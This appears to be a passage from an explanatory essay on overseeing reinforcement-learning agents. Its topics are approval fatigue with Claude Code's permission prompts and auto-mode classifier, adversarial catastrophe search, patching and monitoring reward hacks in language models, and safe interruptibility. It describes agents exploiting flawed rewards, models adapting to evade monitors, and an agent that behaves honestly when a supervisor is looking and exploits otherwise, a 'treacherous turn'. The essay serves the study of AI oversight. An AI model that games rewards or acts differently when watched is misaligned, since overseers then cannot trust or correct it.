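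Watching selectively takes less time if the reviewer knows where to look. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from this group. A reviewer who watched only those 198 tasks would have skipped more than three-quarters of the benchmark and still covered most of the trouble. Reviewers with limited time could sensibly focus on such tasks, because an agent stuck on an impossible task has more reason to look for a way round it. This approach would not have helped with the boat race, where the agent was not stuck.

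### How little a clean record proves

An overseer who sees no exploit for a long time may conclude that there is none. Suppose an exploit occurs with probability p on each observation, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in n observations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

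(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

After an overseer has watched 20,000 frames without seeing the exploit, roughly the number watched in Pong, it could still occur as often as once in every 6,700 frames, or about 2,400 times over the next 16 million. To lower that limit to one in a million, a person would have to watch 3 million frames without seeing the exploit, which takes about 28 days at 0.8 seconds per frame.

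These figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the overseer recognises every exploit on sight. If the overseer notices only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes 3/(dn). The figures also hold only if the agent's behaviour stays the same. An agent in training keeps changing, so a clean record from its first week is weak evidence about what it will do once it is good at the task.

### Approving without reading

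Claude Code originally asked its users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

By August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure proves little by itself. It is more telling that about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to let some commands through without asking, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed altogether.

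Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

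An automatic classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands and let the other 110 through.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, which may have made them careless. Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed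 in other ways.

At a detection rate of 13.6 per cent, the upper limit after n clean observations is about 22/n instead of 3/n. A plan with several recognisable steps gives the overseer more chances to stop it. If ten steps each had an independent 13.6 per cent chance of being caught, the overseer would stop at least one 77 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent per step, the figure would be 40 per cent. But misses are unlikely to be independent, because a person who has stopped reading will miss all ten steps.

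Even with automation, people still need to judge unforeseen exploits. Auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and a program that cheats by looking up the expected answer may do none of these things. The experiment showed that a classifier can apply a known standard far more consistently than a tired person, but it did not test whether either would recognise a new kind of cheating.

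People seem to pay more attention when they have less to approve. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They probably rejected some plans as a matter of taste, since a plan gives people more to disagree with, but a rate that high suggests they were reading the plans.

### Judging cases before they happen

If live review is too slow, too expensive and too tiring, people could judge imagined cases in advance. Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the method of learning rewards from comparisons, proposed this in 2016 as a way of "learning with catastrophes". He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once.

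In his model, a judge can examine any transcript, a record of what an agent observed and did, whether or not the events took place. The judge marks a transcript as catastrophic if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have coped with them. Once the agent is acting in the real world, it cannot consult the judge, and a single real catastrophe counts as failure. All the judging therefore has to happen beforehand. Before each real episode, the developers would do the following:

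1. Search over every possible environment and run the agent in each one.
2. If any run produces a catastrophic transcript, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.

The real episode begins only when the search finds nothing. Christiano noted that this process must end if the agent learns competently, because the number of corrections cannot exceed the number of episodes plus the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy.

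The search is the obstacle because it grows exponentially with the number of steps. If an environment can respond in two ways at each step, 100 steps allow 2¹⁰⁰ histories, or about 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Christiano's practical substitute was an adversary, a second learning system that plays the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. The adversary wins a game if the judge marks the transcript as catastrophic. The agent then trains on that transcript with a reward of −1, and the adversary receives +1. The agent runs a real episode only after the adversary has failed N times in a row. The hope is that if a skilled adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the real world won't either. Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and did not think it could work alone, but he expected it to combine well with other techniques.

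An adversary that produced catastrophes 1,000 times as often as ordinary play would reduce ρ from 100,000 to 100, and the labelling in Pong from 110 days to less than three hours. The judge could also take as long as necessary over each case and would see the whole transcript, so a plan made of harmless-looking steps, like the NetHack agent's, would be easier to recognise.

Developers already do something similar with red teams, people or programs that attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that succeeded, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of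 those that the old one caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This is good evidence that lessons from imagined cases carry over to similar new ones, though an exploit unlike anything the red team thought of would be a much harder test.

Christiano's model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. This cannot be true if the judge looks only at outcomes, because an environment could produce a terrible outcome regardless of the agent's actions. So the judge has to assess whether the agent made a bad decision given what it could have known, which requires understanding the decision.

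He doubted that an unaided person could do this for a powerful system, because it might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge. He wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that was more competent than the agent in training and could reliably find out what the agent knew when it acted. Without that, the adversary could show the judge a real failure, such as the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the object, and the judge would mark it as safe.

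## Whether blocking one exploit prevents the next

If an overseer stops the CoastRunners boat from circling one way, the boat may learn to circle the other way, since it still scores by hitting targets. The case for the veto depends on the assumption that blocking one exploit also prevents its variants, and both theory and experiments give reasons to doubt this.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

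An agent learns an exploit because it scores well, and very similar behaviour will often score well for the same reason. If a ban covers the exploit but not the similar behaviour, training will tend to push the agent towards behaviour that the ban just misses. Saunders and colleagues expected this pattern, called the nearest unblocked strategy, whenever a Blocker was imperfect.

A common illustration is a powerful AI system whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give everyone heroin, so its designers add a penalty for doing that. The system then finds another drug with almost the same effect. The designers can ban that drug too, but there are many others like it.

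The argument has three preconditions:

1. The system searches for whatever scores well. When a ban closes one route to a high score, the search continues and may find another.
2. The domain is rich, meaning that it contains too many possibilities for anyone to describe every close relative of the banned behaviour.
3. Nobody has given the system a complete statement of what is valuable. With such a statement, the close relatives of a bad action would score badly too, and the designers would need no bans.

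The argument fails for tic-tac-toe because it is not a rich domain. Suppose a designer forbids a program from playing in the centre. There are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks, so the designer can check them all. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two. No other square lies on as many lines as the centre, so the program cannot find a close substitute for the banned move.

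Chess is too complex to check in this way, but its rules fully define what counts as winning. A program that accurately judges which moves lead to checkmate needs no list of forbidden moves, while one that judges positions badly might need a list and still not be helped by it. For example, if a fault makes the program move its queen to the right-hand edge of the board, banning that move may only send the queen to the left-hand edge.

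The Atari results fit the argument. There were few variants for the Blocker to miss in Pong, but the agent can die in many places in Road Runner, and it found a second exploit in the top corner of the screen.

### From white vases to all vases

Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase while hurrying through its work. Its owner forbids it to break white vases. On its next round it breaks a blue one, and after another ban it breaks a red one. The owner could go on banning colours indefinitely. But a robot that learned from examples might notice what the bans have in common and conclude that it shouldn't break any vases.

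This would be a reasonable inference. Suppose that vases come in ten colours, and that the robot considers the possibility that its owner cares about only three of them. If it has broken vases of three different colours, the chance that they happened to be exactly those three is

3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8 = 1/120.

If the owner cares about every vase, three objections in a row are certain, so the bans favour the broader rule by 120 to 1. Even a ban on white vases takes some generalisation, since it has to apply in every room and in any light. HIRL relied on the same ability to generalise when it trained a Blocker on individual vetoes.

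One objection is that the same bans support many broad rules equally well. If the owner was at home each time, "break no vases", "break nothing fragile" and "break nothing while the owner is at home" all predict the three bans, so the calculation gives no reason to choose between them. The robot might prefer the simplest rule that fits. That would help with the colours, because "vases" is simpler than a list of white, blue and red ones, but it would do harm wherever the unwanted rule is simpler. For example, if people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is a much simpler theory than any description of what those people value.

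The robot might also have to generalise very far. Going from three vases to all vases is a small step, but the owner would want the robot to infer that it must not lock up small children to stop them making a mess. Such rules seem simple to people because they already share the concepts. For example, people can say "poisonous" in one word, even though the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated.

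A child scolded for breaking a white vase understands that they shouldn't break a blue one either. Language models have absorbed much of this shared understanding from human writing, so the optimistic reply is stronger for them than for an agent that knows only a video game. But this understanding is not enough to prevent reward hacking. When asked, o3 recognised that its hack went against the user's intention, but it had produced the hack anyway. If the agent's reward favours the exploit, whatever does the blocking has to generalise to similar exploits, and the agent's search will tend to find the cases where it generalises wrongly.

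### A war game with changing rules

Traveller, a futuristic war game in which players design fleets on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, provides an early example of patches that opened new loopholes. In 1981, a program called Eurisko won the game's national championship. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Douglas Lenat of Stanford University had the program test fleets in some 10,000 simulated battles. Most human players entered about 20 agile ships with expensive weapons. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. In its first battle, it lost 50 ships and destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20.

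Every player had to hold fuel tenders, or supply ships, back from the fighting. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The rules explicitly permitted this, as Lenat noted in *EURISKO*, but players had only done it in desperation. The organisers then made the exchange slower. According to Lenat, their changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it would not make the whole fleet less agile. Eurisko won again in 1982, and the organisers told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if it won a third time.

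Human players looked for loopholes too. Housman (1982) complained in a draft of proposed rule changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, that many players used robot pilots to get round a limit on pilots, and suggested a more specific rule against robots. Some players also bought single batteries of many weapons they did not intend to fight with, because the damage rules treated single batteries leniently. Other ships were statistically impossible to hit, so Housman proposed that a certain dice roll always hit a fighter.

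Traveller is only a partial test of the argument. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win, so a person did much of the work of finding the tactics. Winning was also Eurisko's intended goal, so its tactics were not reward hacks in the usual sense, only play that the organisers disliked.

The game does show an extra risk of patching by rule, because a new rule changes the consequences of other moves and may make a previously useless tactic worthwhile. A veto that only removed an action would avoid this risk, but HIRL's veto carried it because it also substituted actions and imposed penalties.

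### When a flawed reward is safe to maximise

The nearest unblocked strategy is an informal argument, but it has a mathematical counterpart. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an agent can safely maximise a reward that differs from the one its designer really wants. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the written reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true one. The two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

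J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

An agent that moves from π to π′ raises its score but lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two rewards are unhackable, so training can raise the score in any way without lowering the true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| Written reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | True value | Hackable? | Reason |
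|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | No | A higher score never comes with a lower true value |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 2 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 3 | Yes | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen but are worth less |

The last two rows differ only in the value of the kitchen, so a small misjudgement by the designer can make a safe reward unsafe.

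These answers assume that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If it can also act at random, even the reward in the first row becomes hackable. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. Its average score is 0.9 and its average true value is 1.9. Another policy always cleans only the attic, so its score and true value are both 1. Switching to the second policy raises the score but loses nearly half the true value.

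Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any written reward can be hacked, meaning that a policy can score higher on it while scoring lower on the intended reward. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, the only exceptions are when the two rewards rank every policy in the same order or when one of them treats all policies as equally good. Outside these cases, even a perfect score on the written reward doesn't guarantee a good score on the intended one.

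The proof is short for an agent that can toss a coin at the start of an episode and stick to the result. If neither reward gives every policy the same return, both can be rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the rewards are also unhackable, some policy is best on both scales and another is worst on both. Suppose a third policy gets 0.6 on the written scale and 0.4 on the true one. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the best policy and the worst gets 0.5 on both. Switching from the coin toss to the third policy raises the written return to 0.6 and lowers the true return to 0.4, so the rewards are hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any policy that scores differently on the two scales, with a suitably weighted coin.

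The result still holds if the designer restricts the agent to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness, because any region of policies with some volume, however small, contains enough variation.

If a finite set of policies contains at least two that behave differently, then for any true reward there is an unhackable written reward that ranks the policies differently and is not indifferent between all of them. A designer can find one by gradually changing the true reward into a reward that reverses the order of two policies. Before any pair changes places, some pair becomes tied. Stopping there gives a reward that treats those two policies as equal but does not reverse the true order of any pair. This works because a finite set has gaps between its policies. In a continuous set, some policies are so close together that they would already have changed places.

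The finite result guarantees only that some safe written reward exists, and the designer may have chosen another, like the reward for cleaning just the attic. The definition is also very strict, since two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or training would never come near that pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking, but they still conclude that, in practice, preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the optimisation.

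### How many exploits a veto must remove

A veto limits the set of policies the agent can carry out to those that don't rely on a blocked action. Skalse and colleagues did not analyse vetoes, so applying their results to vetoes is an inference.

Removing policies cannot increase hackability under this definition, since it never creates a new pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. But a veto on some actions seldom leaves a finite set of policies. An agent that can still choose at random between two allowed actions has infinitely many, so the theorem about all policies should apply again to the game that remains. To make the written reward strictly safe, the overseer would have to block enough actions that the written and true rewards ranked the remaining policies the same way, or that one of them gave every remaining policy the same value.

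Most designers would be satisfied as long as the highest-scoring behaviour still allowed is a good one. Even this may require blocking many exploits, as some invented scores for the boat race show.

| Behaviour | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Circling clockwise in the lagoon | 10 | 0 |
| Circling anticlockwise in the lagoon | 9 | 0 |
| Circling somewhere else | 8 | 0 |
| Finishing the race | 7 | 7 |

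When an overseer blocks clockwise circling, the best available score falls from 10 to 9, but the true value to the designer is still 0. A second block lowers the best score to 8, and the true value is still 0 once the agent has found the remaining exploit. The third block raises the true value to 7 because honest work now scores highest. Blocking can therefore seem useless until it removes the last exploit that outscores honest work.

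Another approach in the same example is to improve the agent's racing. If the agent could learn to race well enough to score 9.5, the overseer would need to block only one of the three exploits. The nearest unblocked strategy can be the intended one if it scores high enough.

### Blocking exploits one at a time

Experiments with language models have tried such blocks. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge of its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket. The researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless answer and calculated the "exposure" of each, which is the number of times it should earn a reward in one training step. With 256 answers per step,

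exposure = 256 × (how often the model gives the answer) × (how often the judge accepts it).

If the model gives a worthless answer 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, the exposure is about 3. In each of the 12 main runs where the model learned an exploit, it learned the one with the highest exposure first.

Lyu and colleagues then repeated four of the runs with a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer, and the model learned an exploit in every one. In two of them, the rule blocked the exploit that the model had learned first in the original run. The model learned a different one instead, after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. In the remaining two, the rule blocked the answer that the judge accepted most readily, but the model learned the same exploit as in the original run.

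The replacements were easy to find because Lyu and colleagues had planted all 14 kinds of answer in the model's earlier training, where they made up about a quarter of the examples. Without this preparation, the model gave worthless answers too rarely to learn any exploit in 300 steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when alternatives are plentiful, but provides little evidence about how often they are. Closing nearly every gap at once did work where closing a single gap had not, since no model learned to exploit a judge that accepted each kind of planted answer on at most 0.4 per cent of the problems.

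*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested a much longer series of patches. The researchers rewarded a language model for plans that scored well under a simulated set of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, their system wrote a patch and added it to the rules, and later plans that broke the patch earned nothing. To build 32 of the simulated environments, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. During training, the model rediscovered about 61 per cent of those loopholes, although nobody had asked it to look for any.

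In an environment based on American rules for generic drugs, the patches followed the history of the real law, which legislators have been patching for more than twenty years. The earliest matched a 2003 reform that limited how often a drug company could delay a competitor's application. The next matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision on paying competitors to stay out of the market, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

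Liu and colleagues extended five of the environments from 10 rounds to 100, and the model kept finding new loopholes to the end. Many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, so later plans could comply with the patch and still use the mechanism. Multiplying the scoring penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

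The patches did some good, since most environments reached their highest scores early and later loopholes often scored less. The test was also hard for patching because an AI system wrote the patches, whereas an expert in drug law might have banned the mechanism straight away. The model also earned extra reward for beating the best score so far, which encouraged further searching.

### Monitors without knowledge of the exploit

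In these experiments, each patch targeted an exploit that someone or something had already identified. Stopping an unforeseen exploit requires protection that covers it before anyone has described it. Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda have come closest to testing such protection, in two rounds of experiments with monitors.

The first round, in December 2025, used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and a set of programming problems with a deliberate flaw that let a submitted program replace the function meant to test it. Without a monitor, the model discovered the flaw within about 100 training steps and eventually exploited it on 79 per cent of the test problems. Penalising every hack, using perfect labels, prevented this without making the model worse at programming. Penalties based on a detector trained on examples of the same hack also worked well, and none of the detector's three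 runs ended in hacking.

The researchers also tried screening, which drops a flagged response from training. This resembles a veto that withholds reward but adds no penalty. Even with perfect labels, screening left hacking at 0.9 per cent of responses, compared with almost none under the penalty.

For the second round, Wong, Engels and Nanda added two environments and tested monitors that had less information (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026).

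| Environment | What the designer wants | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | A correct solution | Replacing the tests |
| Medical chat | Advice that agrees with a physician's | Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests |
| Biography | A detailed, accurate and well-written paragraph | Adding invented facts to make the text more detailed |

One kind of monitor was a probe, a small classifier that the researchers trained on data from other tasks to read the model's internal activity. The other was a judge, a larger language model that received a description of the task and a general account of reward hacking but no mention of the loophole. Flagged responses lost reward. The researchers ran every experiment with ten seeds, each giving the training data a different random order.

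In the programming environment, most runs still ended in hacking, whichever monitor was used. The models adapted to the monitors during training, so a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would prevent hacking.

A probe trained on the known exploit did much better. Wong and colleagues trained it on responses from three unmonitored runs, and it suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in runs with seven new seeds. This is a practical way to deal with an exploit that has already appeared in training, but someone has to recognise the exploit first.

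### Random errors and systematic gaps

To test how much accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors that were 70 and 90 per cent accurate suppressed hacking at least as well as the real ones, even where the real ones had been equally or more accurate before training.

The rewards in the programming environment help to explain why. A program earned 0.5 if it could run at all and another 3 if it passed the tests, and a flag from the monitor cost it 3. With a simulated monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time, a successful hack earns on average

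0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

If the model solves 35 per cent of the problems and the monitor wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, an honest attempt earns an average reward of about 1.25, which is more than hacking earns.

A monitor could always catch nine of ten equally common kinds of hack but never the tenth. It would also catch 90 per cent of hacks before training, but the incentives would be very different.

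| | Random errors | One systematic gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks caught before training | 90% | 90% |
| Average reward for the nine kinds | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average reward for the tenth kind | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Average reward for honest work | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The break-even calculation for penalties applies to each kind of hack separately. If the monitor's errors are random, every kind is unprofitable, but if the monitor has a gap and consistently misses one kind, that kind is worth almost three times as much as honest work. As training shifts the model towards that kind, the share of hacks that the monitor catches falls from 90 per cent towards zero. The top corner of the screen in Road Runner was probably such a gap.

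Adding monitors helps only if they miss different hacks. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of hacks independently, both will miss only 1 per cent, but if they miss the same hacks, the second adds nothing. Wong and colleagues found signs that judges share weaknesses. During three of the programming runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three other judges, not used in that training, fell by 30 to 34 per cent. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might share fewer weaknesses.

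Human overseers make both random and systematic errors. A tired overseer who approves a dangerous command may catch the same command an hour later, so such lapses are at least partly random. An overseer who does not see why eating a yellow mold matters will approve it every time. For an exploit that nobody foresaw, systematic errors are the greater worry, and more rest or attention would not remove them.

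### Better monitors and easier problems

Wong and colleagues used their findings to improve the monitors for the other two environments. They made the monitors flag more responses and replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones. They also used screening instead of a penalty for probes, and a more capable judge otherwise.

In medical chat, the improved judge lowered the rate of hacking by about 23 percentage points compared with having no monitor, and the improved probe lowered it by about 22. Both rates were roughly that of a model trained without the loophole. In biography writing, the original judge gave no protection, while the improved one reduced hacking by 86 points. The improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. This probe detected 68 per cent of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged as the model learned to hack.

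The monitors achieved these large gains without a description of the loophole, so a general detector can sometimes catch the nearest unblocked strategy. But the results still depended on some knowledge of the exploit. Wong and colleagues set the judges' thresholds with examples from the same environments, and they could tell which designs worked because they knew which exploit to count. Someone facing an unknown exploit would have neither advantage. The experiments also used a single small model, and larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways.

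Small or infrequent penalties failed to stop hacking in the programming environment, and increasing the penalty was not a solution either. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to how strongly the probe indicated hacking and doubled its weight, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40 per cent of runs.

Even without a monitor, hacking was less common on easier problems, emerging in 60 per cent of runs on the easy programming problems and in every run on the hard ones. Lyu and colleagues likewise saw exploits only on hard problems, partly because of how their learning algorithm scales rewards. In Road Runner, too, dying on Level 1 gave the agent a higher score only while it played Level 2 badly. When doing the task as intended earns more reward, fewer exploits can outscore it, including exploits nobody has foreseen.

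Stopping a known hack can also reduce other kinds of misbehaviour. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a large language model that learned to hack its training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Penalising the hacks they detected reduced this other misbehaviour. However, their detector had access to the correct labels, so the result supports penalising hacks that can be identified but does not establish how well a penalty would work against hacks that a monitor systematically misses.

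## How learning algorithms respond when their actions are overruled

The argument for the veto also depends on the agent not learning to work around it. Whether the agent learns to do so depends on what its learning algorithm optimises. Some algorithms take every veto into account and search for ways around it, while others learn as if there were no overseer.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

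*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Outdoor work therefore yields only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted it to go out, but the interruptions have changed the task it is learning.

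Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it during training, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best without further interruptions. Such an agent neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) remarks that anyone can install a kill switch, but the real challenge is to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

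"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as something the world does to the agent. It proves that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is then safely interruptible. A modified version of an idealised agent that no computer could run is also safely interruptible, though in a weaker sense. The proofs require interruptions to fail sometimes during training, because an agent that people always stop at the same point may never find out what lies beyond it.

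Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the operator had written a correct reward function. If the function can be exploited, the exploit may earn the most reward when nobody interrupts the agent. A safely interruptible boat in CoastRunners would not resist the overseer, but it would keep trying to circle the lagoon. The argument for the veto depends on an agent that learns enough from vetoes to drop the exploit without learning to get round them.

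### The chosen action and the executed action

Langlois and Everitt (2021) developed a more general framework in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their "modified-action Markov decision process" adds a rule that can change the agent's action before it reaches the environment. The chosen policy, π(a | s), is the probability that the agent selects action a in state s. The executed policy, π̇(a | s), is the probability that a reaches the environment.

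Suppose an agent chooses an exploit 70 per cent of the time, honest work 20 per cent and waiting 10 per cent. If an overseer forbids the exploit and the agent has to choose again, the executed policy is two-thirds honest work and one-third waiting. The framework also covers an overseer who judges the whole policy, for example by simulating the agent elsewhere or inspecting its neural network.

Q-learning and a related algorithm called Sarsa both keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the return that the agent expects from taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the executed action towards a target:

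Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[target − Q(s, a)],

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The target consists of the reward r and the estimated value of the next state, s′. Sarsa needs to know the agent's next action, a′, and Langlois and Everitt pointed out that this could mean the chosen action or the executed one.

| Algorithm | Target | Source of the next action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The action with the highest estimate |
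| Virtual Sarsa | r + γQ(s′, a′) | The chosen policy, π |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γQ(s′, a′) | The executed policy, π̇ |

Only empirical Sarsa includes the veto in its update target. Suppose that an agent is about to enter a room where it has learned that an exploit gives a reward of 10 and honest work gives 4. It plans to use the exploit, but the overseer now replaces that action with a shutdown, which gives a reward of −3. Without discounting, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value entering the room at 10, while empirical Sarsa values it at −3. An agent using empirical Sarsa will therefore stay out. If it finds itself in the room anyway, it will still try the exploit, because its learned values there are 10 for the exploit and 4 for honest work.

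### Which vetoes count

Langlois and Everitt proved that this pattern holds in general. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge on the policy that would be best without an overseer. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later vetoes but ignores the possibility of a veto on its current action. Any policy it settles on has this property, but in some environments no such policy exists.

Other algorithms keep no table and search for policies that earn a high total reward. Evolution strategies, for example, try random variations of a policy and move towards those that score well. They take every veto into account, because a policy's score includes the effect of any veto it provokes.

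An agent can avoid a veto in two ways. It can move to a situation where the veto is weaker, for example by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch. It can also change how its policy looks, so that the overseer sees no reason to step in. Direct reward maximisation gives an agent an incentive to do both. Empirical Sarsa gives it an incentive only to change the situation, and that incentive disappears if the agent is trained to maximise only the immediate reward. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa give it neither incentive.

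*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, later questioned the kind of causal diagram that Langlois and Everitt used to analyse these incentives. The paper redrew the diagram for this case because the original could suggest that the agent sees the overseer's change before acting. The results about the algorithms do not depend on the diagram, since Langlois and Everitt derived them from the update rules. The paper also noted that ignoring overrides is generally a poor strategy for the agent. Q-learning agents leave the overseer alone only because the algorithm fails to maximise reward in this setting.

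The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require the agent to keep executing every action in every state, which a perfect veto prevents. If the overseer stops every attempt at an exploit and the algorithm updates only the entries for executed actions, the exploit's entry never changes from its starting value. Such an agent therefore learns what an exploit is worth only when the overseer misses an attempt.

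### Three states and a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in an environment with three states. In the first state, the agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and one time in ten it got the opposite of its choice. It could then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward.

| | Complete honestly | Exploit the flaw | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
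| For real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Whenever the agent reached the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort the real task. The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times, for 10 million steps per run, and each algorithm reached the same policy in all of its runs. The average rewards below follow from the table of rewards and the one-in-ten chance of a switch.

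| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour for real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

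The Q-learning and Sarsa agents all started with the honest policy because they broke ties between equal estimates by taking the first action on a list. They earned close to 2, then switched to a policy that earned less. Random exploration during training helps explain the switch. With Langlois and Everitt's settings, the simulated agent did something other than exploit about one time in 15, so the supervisor sometimes let a real exploit through. The table then recorded 3 for exploiting and 2 for honest work, and the forced aborts changed neither entry.

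The evolution strategy needed far more training data, but it found the policy with the highest reward. Its agent behaved honestly in the simulation, where the supervisor was looking, and exploited the flaw outside the simulation. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent holds back in some situations so that a supervisor will let it proceed where more is at stake. The algorithm found this policy without any concept of a supervisor, by trying many policies and keeping what scored well.

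### The case for open attempts

Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best of the four, although they earn the least reward. They attempt the exploit every time, which makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the overseer. After blocking the same exploit many times, the overseer has good reason to fix the flaw. An overseer of the agent trained with the evolution strategy would see no misbehavior.

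This is a good argument while the reward can still be fixed and the veto stays in place. The agents keep attempting the exploit, so it succeeds whenever the overseer lapses, and it would resume immediately if the veto were lifted. The supervisor in the experiment also knew exactly which action was the exploit.

Open attempts could still help with an exploit that nobody foresaw, because an overseer who misses it once may catch it on a later attempt, unless the action never looks wrong to them.

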